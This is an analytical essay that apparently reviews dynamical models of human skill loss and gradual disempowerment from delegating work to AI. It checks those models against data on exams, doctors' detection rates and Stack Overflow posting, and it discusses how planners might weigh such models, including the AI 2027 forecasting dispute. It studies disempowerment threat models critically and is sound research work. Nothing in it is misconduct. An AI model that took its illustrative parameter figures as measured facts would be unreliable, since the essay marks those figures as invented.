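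The model's more drastic outcomes require more extreme parameter values. The stable state can disappear if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, but only if AI's maximum effect is at least 1.23 times that contribution. At full strength, better reasoning would then make people accumulate less knowledge. The model can also produce an endless cycle with a period of 31.5 years, but only if knowledge harms reasoning. Reasoning then varies between about 9 and 43, so even its peak is nearly four standard deviations below today's average. Jolakoski and colleagues present this cycle as a structural possibility, and it seems to be no more than that.

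### Models that measure something else

Some related models don't fit the table because they have no variable for human ability. Acemoglu and colleagues' companion paper on AI aggregation extends a standard model in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with an average of the opinions around them. An AI trains on those opinions and feeds a summary back. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights reliably improves what people learn, though nobody falls into a trap. AI systems that train on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting the paper considers, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

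An older model by Peterson also gives a conditional answer. A 20 percent discount on AI-generated content puts public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does, but learners can respond by paying for traditional sources if they find them worthwhile.

Some models of delegation have good outcomes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews simulations of a dilemma in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. When people can choose to let an artificial agent act for them, the most beneficial option in the long run is an agent whose behaviour is set in advance. These simulations measure whether a group cooperates, not whether its members can still act without the agent.

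In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, Qian and Liu (2025) simulate an economy of human workers and AI agents. Total output rises substantially, especially when the agents benefit from working with one another. This result neither supports nor contradicts the models of decline, because output could rise even as people lost all influence over what the economy produced.

### How independent the models are

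The most consistent result is that people who delegate heavily lose some unaided ability, but the models that contain this result come close to assuming it. Frigerio and colleagues note that their rule for skill has the same learning and forgetting structure as other recent models of AI and skill. Agreement among equations of this form, g − mS, adds very little, as with the predator-prey models that Räz showed to be special cases of one general model. Psychologists already had good evidence that people forget what they don't practise.

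The modellers also draw on the same few studies. Wu and colleagues and Jolakoski and colleagues both cite an essay-writing experiment with 54 adults, only 18 of whom volunteered for the final session. Battu and Meng both rely on the same two experiments about how AI affects professionals' work. If these findings are misleading, several models will lose support at once.

The comparison that Frigerio and colleagues make within their own model is more informative than several new models with similar equations would be. Removing one suspect simplification, with everything else unchanged, greatly weakens their result. Huang and Vishnoi report that their two attractors remain when they add uneven AI performance, several skills at once, or some learning from the AI's answers. That is useful evidence that the trap doesn't depend on one convenient formula, though reliance still follows performance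 in their model.

Tipping has some support across models, provided that people keep choosing whatever performs better today and little pulls them back. There is less support for permanent loss of ability, which requires strongly increasing returns in Battu's model and compounding debt in Meng's. In several of the other models, ability recovers once AI use falls far enough.

None of these models includes an institution that notices the decline and reacts, although several authors recommend policies and Battu points out that organisations might respond to falling capacity with protected training. Jedlička finds a similar gap in written scenarios of gradual disempowerment, which all assume that AI progress continues without interruption.

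A limit on delegation illustrates how much this omission could matter. If a professional body capped the share of tasks that people may delegate in Huang and Vishnoi's model, and the AI performed at 0.5, any cap below one third would remove the low-skill attractor, because people would practise enough to overtake the AI and then prefer their own work. If the AI performed at 0.9, the cap would have to be about 5 percent. Institutions could therefore easily prevent the trap when AI is mediocre, but few professions would accept the cap needed for an excellent AI.

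The seven models in the table also measure what people can do, whereas gradual disempowerment is about whether people still have influence. People can lose a skill but keep their votes and property, or keep every skill and have no bargaining power. Sahoo comes closer to the hypothesis by describing how the economy, politics and culture could decline together as each fails to correct the others. But the published equation covers only institutional capacity, and the links between the three systems are described only in words. In the earlier two-equation example, the strength of such links determined whether losses stayed limited or kept growing, and Sahoo doesn't specify how strong they are.

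## What data can add to a possible mechanism

A model of human decline remains a how-possibly explanation until someone finds its causes at work in real people. Research on stomach ulcers shows how that can happen. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the suspected bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, so the parts of their mechanism existed. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and soon developed an inflamed stomach, which suggested that they were strong enough to do damage. Doctors who blamed stomach acid could accept both findings, but the two theories predicted different results from treatment. If bacteria caused ulcers, a short course of antibiotics should stop them from coming back, while patients who took only acid-reducing drugs should have to keep taking them indefinitely. Trials showed that antibiotics worked.

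Schelling's explanation of segregation by preferences was never tested against discrimination, because nobody had data on which the two explanations made different predictions. Two of the models of AI and human decline have some supporting data, and for both we can ask whether other explanations would predict the same data.

### Four rates from four measurements

Park and colleagues took β, the rate at which people forget skills they delegate, from studies in four fields. Each study supplied one number, which they read as the share of ability lost after a known time t with a tool. If ability shrinks by the same percentage in every unit of time, that number fixes the rate:

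β = −ln(1 − decline)/t

For example, doctors screening for bowel growths found 21 percent fewer after 12 weeks with AI, so β is −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. The last column of the table gives the time unit in which each rate would equal 0.03, the value used in the model's simulations.

| Field | Finding | Fitted β | Matching time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Exam scores 17% lower after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 0.6 sessions |
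| Endoscopy | Detection rate 21% lower after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 1.5 weeks |
| Spatial memory | Loss of about 30% over 36 months | 0.01 per month | 3 months |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task after about 240 months | 0.002 per month | 15 months |

The formula has one free number per field, β, so it can fit any decline, and none of these fits could have failed. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the exercise is valuable because one structure fits four different fields. The same structure would fit any four declines. They also report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are measured per month, the endoscopists' rate is over 40 times the pilots'.

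A second measurement in any field would have been far more informative. The doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion every week, it would be about 10 percent after a year. A linear decline would take it to about 2 percent, and one that levelled off after 12 weeks would leave it at about 22 percent.

### What the studies measured

The 17 percent gap in education is between students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 and students who practised without it. The second group was still learning. In the model's equations, people who delegate everything stop learning even if they forget nothing, so the gap could arise with β equal to zero.

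Another group of students used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers and did not fall behind. Park and colleagues count this as preliminary support for two attractors, because students who kept practising did well and those who delegated did not. But people who practise more also keep more skill in models with a single attractor.

The endoscopy study comes closest to measuring forgetting. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews this study, in which 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI. Researchers compared 795 from the three months before the doctors' centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall. Allowing only for sampling error, the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which puts β between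 about 0.005 and 0.04 per week.

The evidence for the other two rates is weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Park and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory over that period and call it consistent with a loss of about 30 percent. But a correlation measures how closely two things move together, so −0.68 could accompany a loss of 3 percent or 60 percent. With only 13 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9.

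Park and colleagues assume that if 38 percent of pilots fail a task that nearly all once passed, the pilots' average ability has fallen by 38 percent. But if ability averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark were 80, 98 percent of pilots would pass. The average would then have to fall only 17 percent, to 83, for 38 percent to fail.

People do forget what they don't practise, so this part of the mechanism exists, though its strength is uncertain. The model's trap, however, comes from its delegation equation. To support that equation, Park and colleagues cite programmers who accepted 34 percent of an AI tool's suggestions, up from 30 percent six months earlier, and a study in which 42 percent of non-expert physicians accepted wrong AI diagnoses. These findings are evidence that people rely on AI, sometimes too much. But the trap also requires that people who have delegated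 everything never take a task back, and that they copy one another even when the AI is useless. No study in the paper tests either assumption.

### School scores in fifteen countries

The paper's largest data set comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using three parameters: a learning rate α of 0.013, a forgetting rate β of 0.004, and a score of 787 to represent full skill. The fit accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.946).

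This fit uses only the first of the model's two equations, with the share of a country's people who use the internet standing in for delegation. The AI's capability, K, doesn't appear, and the last scores date from before ChatGPT's release. Even a perfect fit would therefore not be evidence for a critical level of AI or for two attractors. Internet use is also a poor measure of delegation. Even if 97 percent of Swedes are online, that doesn't mean they delegate 97 percent of their mathematics. The OECD now has a closer measure, the share of students who use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. In 2025 it was 46 percent across its member countries.

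Two simpler models fit the scores better. Exponential decay with one shared rate and a separate starting level for each country has an R² of 0.961, and a separate straight line for each country has an R² of 0.981. Park and colleagues prefer their own equation because it has 3 parameters, while exponential decay has 16 and the straight lines have 30. They compare the models by BIC, which penalises each extra parameter and is better when lower. The BIC is 521 for their equation, 547 for exponential decay and 541 for the straight lines.

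That comparison favours the equation. Under the equation, skill grows fastest where few people are online, so if every country had started at the same level, Indonesia would soon have overtaken Finland. To match the real scores, the equation must take each country's starting level from the data, as exponential decay does, but the BIC penalises only exponential decay for those 15 starting levels. Counting them for both models raises the equation's BIC to about 590, the worst of the three. Counting them for neither lowers exponential decay's BIC to about 478, which is better than the equation's 521.

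The R² is high largely because countries' scores differ so much. The reported BIC values imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 52 points and that the equation's typical error is about 12. Predicting that no country's score ever changes would give an R² of 0.90 even if the typical error were 16 points.

Newer results allow a harder test of the equation. With the fitted rates, and time in years, a country that delegated everything and taught nothing would lose about 4 percent of its score in ten years, which is at most 24 points if it started below 600. A country where nobody was online could gain at most 26 points in that time. For two countries in the fitted data, the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports larger ten-year trends in mathematics, −45 points for Finland and +35 for Türkiye. A learning rate at the top of its confidence interval would allow Türkiye's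 gain, but no learning rate allows Finland's loss, because learning only raises scores in the equation. The OECD average also fell 9 points between 2022 and 2025, more than the 6 the equation allows.

So something besides the modelled forgetting is lowering scores. The OECD suggests several possible causes of the decline in reading, including shorter attention, classroom disorder, school absence and the pandemic. In most countries students also reported making less effort on the test, which would lower scores without any loss of skill. The OECD (2026) found that students who did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who did. Delegation harming learning would fit this result, but weaker students may also be more likely to ask AI for a draft.

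Park and colleagues sometimes count a failed prediction as support for their model. The average OECD mathematics score fell 5.6 percent in two decades, less than the model predicted, and they call this "itself a validating prediction" because it suggests that calculator-like tools are safe. If either a larger or a smaller fall would support the model, the scores are not a test of it.

### Has AI already passed the critical level?

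Park and colleagues concede that "current evidence supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions". The boldest of those predictions is that AI capability has a critical level of about 0.85.

Their scale for K compares AI with human experts on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just above the critical level, but a lower published estimate of its bar exam result would reduce that to 0.83, just below it. Their table ends in April 2025 with GPT-4.1 at 0.96. Today's AI systems are much stronger, so K on the same scale is now at or very near 1, where full delegation is inevitable in the model.

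Nobody can check this yet, because the paper doesn't specify how long a unit of model time is. If K had been 1 since April 2025, and society had started where the paper's simulations do, with a skill of 0.8 and 10 percent of tasks delegated, skill in December 2026 would be about 0.64 with a unit of one month and about 0.81 with a unit of one year. The model is therefore consistent with both a serious loss and a slight gain. The measured decay rates don't settle the length of a unit, since they imply a week and a half for endoscopists, 15 months for pilots, and seven and a half years for the school scores.

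The scale also stops at 1, so an AI that matches experts on all four exams gets the same K as one that far surpasses them. K therefore no longer measures improvement from one year's AI to the next.

A smaller experiment could still test the model's distinctive predictions. Schools could randomly assign classes AI helpers that are right 60, 70, 80, 90 or 95 percent of the time, then test the students without AI. Unaided skill should drop sharply between two neighbouring groups if there is a critical level of AI accuracy, and decline smoothly if skill simply depends on practice. Recovery also differs between models. In the model of Park and colleagues, people who have lost 90 percent of a skill relearn slowly at first, and about 2.6 times faster once they are back to half their original skill. In models where practice adds the same amount whatever a person's skill, recovery is fastest at the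 start.

Governments occasionally ban AI tools, which makes natural experiments possible. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) found that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, programmers there became less likely to release new software than programmers in France and Austria. This is evidence that programmers relied on the tool, but the ban lasted only about a month, so the study can't show whether lost skill comes back.

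### Where the programmers' questions went

Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse is not fitted to data. Supporters most often point to Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. It seems a good match for the model, in which people's effort leaves behind a little knowledge that others can use.

According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of their study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated a 15.6 percent fall in posts by comparing Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites. Another team first reported a fall of 2.6 percent and later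 14 percent.

Total collapse requires programmers' effort elasticity to be above 4. The fall in posting, whatever its exact size, doesn't show whether the elasticity is that high, because nobody has measured how much ChatGPT reduced the return to learning. If posting measures effort, a 25 percent fall implies an elasticity above 4 only if the return fell by less than about 7 percent. If the return fell by 13 percent, the elasticity is about 2, and total collapse can't happen in the basic model.

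The kind of question that disappeared also matters. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7 percent within three years of the release of generative AI, while advanced questions rose from about 13 percent to 58 percent. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the largest early drops were in the most widely used languages. The site usually already has an answer to a beginner's question about a popular language, so losing the question takes little away from shared knowledge. Given the change in shares, the number of advanced questions has fallen only if the total has dropped by more than 77 percent.

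Kallel and El Louadi suggest instead that programmers reason as much as before, but in private chats, company wikis or text that AI companies use for training. They rightly say that counts from a single platform can't distinguish this from a real loss. But the model includes only knowledge that reaches other people, so a move to private chats would still shrink the shared stock of knowledge. A company wiki would preserve some of it for a smaller group. Training data could preserve much more if the AI passes on what it learned from one user to the next. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need records from AI companies or regular tests of what programmers know without AI.

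If people were generally asking chatbots instead of one another, other sites should have lost questions too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities that give advice on practical subjects, such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the others, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. AI-detection software found too little AI-written text to hide a substantial drop in human posts.

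Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They still found differences as large as the published estimates, because the communities were already on different trends. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell 18 percent after the release, but those communities had already been shrinking at about that rate, so the drop alone does not show an effect of AI.

Their study doesn't refute the evidence from Stack Overflow. Early ChatGPT may have been better at programming than at legal advice, and a general drift between websites would not explain why basic programming questions in particular disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model predicts this kind of unevenness, with losses where AI is accurate and people seek answers only to finish a task. But the Reddit result is a good reason not to extend a finding about programmers to everyone else.

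### Pushing a lake toward its threshold

Ecologists have tested a two-attractor model by intervening in a lake. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported an experiment on two neighbouring lakes in Michigan. In one, small fish dominated and kept largemouth bass scarce by eating or competing with the young bass. When adult bass are plentiful, they eat the small fish, and more of their young survive. Either state can therefore maintain itself. Carpenter's team gradually added bass to the lake dominated by small fish over three years and left the other alone for comparison.

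Theory predicted that a system near a threshold would recover more slowly from small disturbances, so quantities such as the amount of algae should fluctuate more widely before the switch. These signs appeared in the lake with added bass more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

The experiment tested the mechanism much more severely than the school scores tested Park and colleagues' model. Ecologists already knew what bass and small fish eat, the team controlled the supposed cause, and the untouched lake helped to rule out the weather. But the team did not remove the bass to see whether the lake would stay in its new state. Slower recovery can also precede a change that is easy to reverse, so it does not prove that the lake had two attractors.

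The influence equation produces the same kind of warning sign. The table shows how long a small disturbance takes to shrink by half when influence is at its upper attractor, which disappears at e = 1.25.

| Erosion rate e | Time for half the disturbance to fade |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 1.10 | 1.3 |
| 1.20 | 2.1 |
| 1.24 | 4.4 |

Recovery hardly slows until e is within about 4 percent of the critical value. A government that waited for a clear signal would have little time left to act if erosion were rising quickly.

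### Experiments a society could allow

No government could ethically push its people toward a threshold to find out whether they can get back. But researchers can study small disturbances and compare groups within a society. For example, a health service could measure how well all its doctors work without AI, then introduce it in some hospitals a year before others. The baseline is the easiest data to lose, because nobody can measure it once every hospital uses AI.

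The service could also run AI-free weeks in randomly chosen departments and record how long staff take to regain their old performance. Aviation is close to doing this already, since the US regulator recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. A longer recovery each year would be a warning.

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for such signals. Their equations also predict that when skill is close to full, a small increase in delegation to AI will fade at a rate proportional to 1 − K. At baseline values, half of the increase would be gone after about 9 time units if K is 0.85, and after 35 if K is 0.96. Researchers could test this by giving people a free trial of a better tool and tracking how quickly they return to their old habits.

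A city could test influence as well as skill by letting AI recommend decisions on building permits in some districts but not others, then recording how often officials overrule it and whether residents' appeals still succeed. If AI weakened the officials' control, the city could return the decisions to them and see whether their control recovered. But those officials could borrow experienced staff from a neighboring district, which would be impossible if every office in the country had delegated its work at the same time.

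## How much weight such models deserve in strategy

Experiments like these would take years, and governments, AI companies and charities will make many decisions about AI before the results arrive. Most people would want to give the models some weight in those decisions, even though nobody has measured the causes in them, without planning as if the collapse in the equations were coming. A little arithmetic helps to work out how much weight to give them.

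### How far one model should move a belief

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that gradual disempowerment is a real danger, which means odds of 1 to 9. A paper then appears in which a few equations about people and AI lead to human decline. If the danger is real, the probability that someone would publish such a model is high, say 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is still perhaps 0.8, because many researchers worry about the subject and it is easy to write equations that produce a collapse. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 9, and the minister's belief should rise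 from 10 to about 11 percent.

Now suppose the modeller had let critics choose how to change the model. They added a steady inflow of influence, replaced the S-shaped curve and let people take back tasks they had delegated, and the collapse still occurred in every variant. If the probability of this result is 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the minister's belief should rise to 40 percent. Even if the tested model has the same equations as the untested one, it is stronger evidence because the collapse could easily have disappeared when the critics changed the model.

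The minister can't expect such a test to justify more worry. On these figures, there is an 85 percent chance that the collapse won't survive the test, which would lower the minister's belief to just under 5 percent. Before the test, the average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by probability, is still 10 percent.

A ratio of 6 also requires critics who know how institutions work and choose variants they find realistic. If they only changed the parameters of an equation with a built-in attractor, the collapse would still appear whether or not the danger was real, and the ratio would be close to 1.

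How much the change in belief matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent the loss. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than 1 divided by its size. Moving from 10 to 11 percent changes the decision only if the loss is between about 9 and 10 units, while moving from 10 to 40 percent changes it for any loss between 2.5 and 10. If the loss is 100 units, the precaution is already worth taking at 10 percent, so neither change affects the decision.

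### Why ten models can count for little more than one

If ten untested models were independent, each would multiply the minister's odds by 1.125. Together they would multiply the odds by about 3.2, raising the minister's belief from 10 to 27 percent.

But once one modeller has found an equation for delegation that leads to collapse, others who adopt it will get a collapse too, whatever is true of real societies. Suppose that each of the nine models after the first had a 0.95 probability of ending in decline if the danger is real and 0.94 if it is not. The nine would multiply the odds of the danger by only 1.1, which would raise belief in it from about 11 percent to 12 percent. One more model that collapsed without the shared equation could add more than those nine.

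The same test applies to optimistic models. Someone will probably publish a model in which people live well on their share of a growing economy, whether or not people will really keep that share. If the probability of such a publication is 0.9 without a danger and 0.8 with one, the model should lower the minister's belief in the danger from 10 to 9 percent. The model would deserve much more weight if its result held after pessimists had been free to change it, for example by letting the owners of the machines rewrite the property laws. With the earlier figures of 0.6 and 0.1 reversed, such a result would reduce the minister's belief to about 2 percent.

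### Probabilities that hold only in model-land

Modellers often assign a probability to an outcome by running a model many times with randomly chosen parameters and counting how often it occurs. Suppose a researcher does this with the influence equation, starting each run at h = 0.8 and drawing the erosion rate e uniformly between 1 and 1.5. About half the runs end in collapse, because the upper attractor disappears when e passes 1.25. If the researcher uses the smooth curve h/(0.4 + h) instead of the S-shaped one, no run collapses. The same uncertainty about e therefore gives a 50 percent or zero chance of collapse depending on the curve, a choice the percentage doesn't reflect.

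*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) calls the imaginary world in which simulations are perfect "model-land". A model's probabilities are correct there. Anyone who presents them as probabilities of real events is making a hidden expert judgement that the model's form is exactly right, and modellers often know that it isn't.

Errors in a model's equations are harder to deal with than errors in its starting values. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting values can grow into a large error in the forecast, which is called the butterfly effect. Weather forecasters allow for this by running a model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a "hawkmoth effect", in which slightly wrong equations eventually give badly wrong forecasts even from a perfect starting point. Running several models is a weaker remedy for this problem. A model has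 a limited number of starting values, but there is no limit to the equations someone could write, so nobody can say what share of the plausible ones a set of models covers.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and colleagues have disputed how common the hawkmoth effect is. The influence equation isn't chaotic, so the effect doesn't apply to it directly. The equation's forecasts depend on its form simply because one curve creates a threshold and the other doesn't.

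Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth made a related criticism of the United Kingdom's 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for local conditions decades ahead. The project estimated how far its main climate model might be from the real climate partly by comparing it with other climate models. If the models have errors in common, that comparison underestimates the main model's error.

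Thompson and Smith see two ways to get from a model's results to conclusions about the real world. For tasks like weather forecasting, people can test a model repeatedly on new data and learn how far to trust it. For tasks like projecting the climate of 2100, the outcome comes too late to test the model, so people have to rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to reality. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's models gave a 90 percent chance that the temperature in 2100 would fall within a certain range, but its experts judged the chance to be only about two thirds. They therefore put the chance of a temperature outside the range at about a third, more than three times what the models implied.

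Modellers of human disempowerment lack the physics and past records that climate modellers rely on, so a similar correction would have to be larger. It isn't clear that anyone has the expertise to say how large.

The best available model may still not be good enough to use in a decision. Thompson and Smith work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to allocate it. A forecast of a heatwave in Pakistan can be reliable several days ahead, so staff can act on it. If a forecast for another hazard carries almost no information, they do better to ignore it and spend the time on other considerations. By this standard, a city could reasonably give the influence equation no weight in deciding how many inspectors to employ, but still use it to decide what to record about them.

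### Models as a source of serious possibilities

The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have defended a more modest use of climate models, which is to help list possible outcomes without estimating how likely they are. A planner then asks how a policy would fare under each outcome.

Betz asked why anyone should regard the results of climate models as possible when the models contain assumptions known to be false. One of his answers drew on Sugden's idea of credible worlds, so it is open to the same doubts about whether credible things are possible. Katzav's standard doesn't depend on how believable a story seems. Roughly, an outcome is a real possibility if it is compatible with the basic way the system works and nothing we know rules it out.

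By this standard, a collapse model is useful for challenging plans about AI. A government might plan to let AI systems take over benefit decisions and reverse the change if officials lose control. The influence equation raises the possibility that officials might have too little influence left to recover, even after the original conditions return. Anyone who wants to dismiss this possibility has to name something that would rebuild officials' influence, such as courts that still hear appeals, and give evidence that it would work. That is a fair demand, and meeting it would improve the plan even if the equation turned out to be wrong.

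But planners can't choose a policy from a list of possibilities alone, because nearly every policy has a possible disaster attached to it. People might permanently lose their influence if they hand decisions to AI, but refusing to do so might delay a treatment that would have saved many lives. Planners who avoid every policy with a conceivable catastrophe will have almost none left, so they need some way to compare policies without knowing which possibility is the real one.

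### Choosing a policy under two different equations

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision-making, a method for long-term problems such as climate change and water supply. Analysts run each policy through many models without first agreeing on which model is best. They look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, then search for the conditions in which it fails and try to repair it.

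The influence model can illustrate this. Suppose AI has raised the erosion rate e from 1 to 1.3, and a government doesn't know whether influence follows the S-shaped curve, which has a tipping point, or the smooth one. Human influence starts at the attractor for e = 1, which is 0.8 in the tipping version and 0.6 in the smooth version. The government can try to bring e back to 1. It can also create a floor through protected rights, which add a constant inflow b of 0.05. The table gives the level at which influence settles.

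| Policy | Tipping version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.37 |
| Wait until influence has settled, then cut e to 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Add the floor at once and leave e at 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Add the floor at once and cut e to 1 later | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Waiting and then cutting e works only in the smooth version. The floor works in both versions if a level above 0.4 is acceptable. In the tipping version, the high state exists at e = 1.3 only because of the floor, and in the smooth version the floor raises influence a little.

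A government that could afford both measures wouldn't need to know which curve was right. If it could afford only one, it could compare its regrets, meaning how much worse each choice would turn out than the better one under the true curve. The regret would be 0.53 for waiting if the tipping version were right, and 0.16 for the floor if the smooth one were right. The floor would give the higher average level of influence as long as the tipping version had more than about a 23 percent chance of being right. The government therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that figure.

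The timing of the floor also matters. Without a floor, influence in the tipping version falls below 0.23 after about 13 units of time. A floor introduced later than that leaves influence at about 0.05 for as long as e stays at 1.3, though cutting e to 1 later would still bring influence back to 0.88.

The next step is to look for conditions under which the policy fails. With the floor at 0.05, the high state in the tipping version disappears once e passes about 1.38. If the government fears that e could reach 1.5, it needs a larger floor. An inflow of 0.125 would hold influence at about 0.47.

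The floor could also fail in a more troubling way, because the equation treats it as a constant but people may need influence to defend their rights. If the inflow shrinks in proportion to people's remaining influence, it becomes 0.05h, which has the same effect as lowering e from 1.3 to 1.25. At exactly that value the high state is about to vanish, so any small shock would start a slide to zero. The policy therefore depends on how independent the floor's protection is of people's current influence. A constitution that a weakened electorate can't easily lose is one example of such protection. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that any institution stays independent for long once it no longer needs people.

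Analysts could use the same exercise to test a cap on the accuracy of AI advice, or mandatory practice without AI. But the exercise can only reveal failures that appear in the models they include. A policy that does well under two curves may do badly if, for example, one country's floor makes it lose ground to a rival.

### The curve behind AI 2027

A recent dispute shows what happens when a simple model reaches decision-makers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. One of the story's technical appendices forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

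The forecast was about the date of a technical achievement, not human influence. But the same questions apply, because its simpler version was a small dynamical model with a disputed curve.

Its state variable was the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people an hour. The model started at 15 minutes in 2025 and first took 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is then

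4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon is infinite.

The main complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is that the model predicts a superhuman coder at nearly the same time whatever the starting point. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, expected a superhuman coder to need a time horizon of about ten years. On the model's curve alone, counting 2,000 working hours in a year, an AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches that horizon in about 37 months. An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, reaches it in about 45. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years.

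The data weren't enough to establish this curve either. titotal fitted it and another curve with three adjustable numbers to METR's 11 data points, and the two fits were almost equally good. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting some data over others, and their forecasts for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from mid-2026 to never.

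Running the model backwards exposed another problem. It implied that AI had made research in 2025 about 66 percent faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of only 3 to 30 percent.

### How the forecasters answered

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The backward run had gone wrong because of a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research by a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this made the median date nine months later. With the other corrections, Lifland's median in this version of the model went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

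The team defended the curve by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a trend that speeds up must have been slower earlier. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, since getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would then take about 160 years. But the horizon would still become infinite 45 months after reaching 15 minutes, so the answer doesn't show that the curve is right.

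The team relied mainly on a conceptual argument that growth in AI's time horizon will become faster than exponential. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This seems correct, but it doesn't establish when the faster growth begins or how strong it is. Lifland estimated from experience how much easier each doubling becomes. One comparison suggested that a doubling takes 93 percent as much progress as the one before, and another suggested 70 percent. If progress is steady and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months in the first case and after 15 in the second.

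The deeper disagreement was about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and advised plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive, since even someone deciding whether to start law school assumes something about the next few decades, with or without putting a number on it. It argued that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone, and agreed that plans should be robust, provided they could cope with AI arriving soon.

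The model's curve added little evidence that superhuman coders were near, because it would have produced an early date from almost any data. METR's measurements did provide evidence, and publishing the code allowed someone outside the project to find an error that shifted the forecast by nine months. The corrections would have undermined a plan that made sense only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above one half, but not a plan that needed a chance above 10 percent.

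### What moved the dates afterwards

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI Futures Model* that the new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. They attributed more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence. With Lifland's median parameters, for example, the date moved five years later. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated, and another came from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

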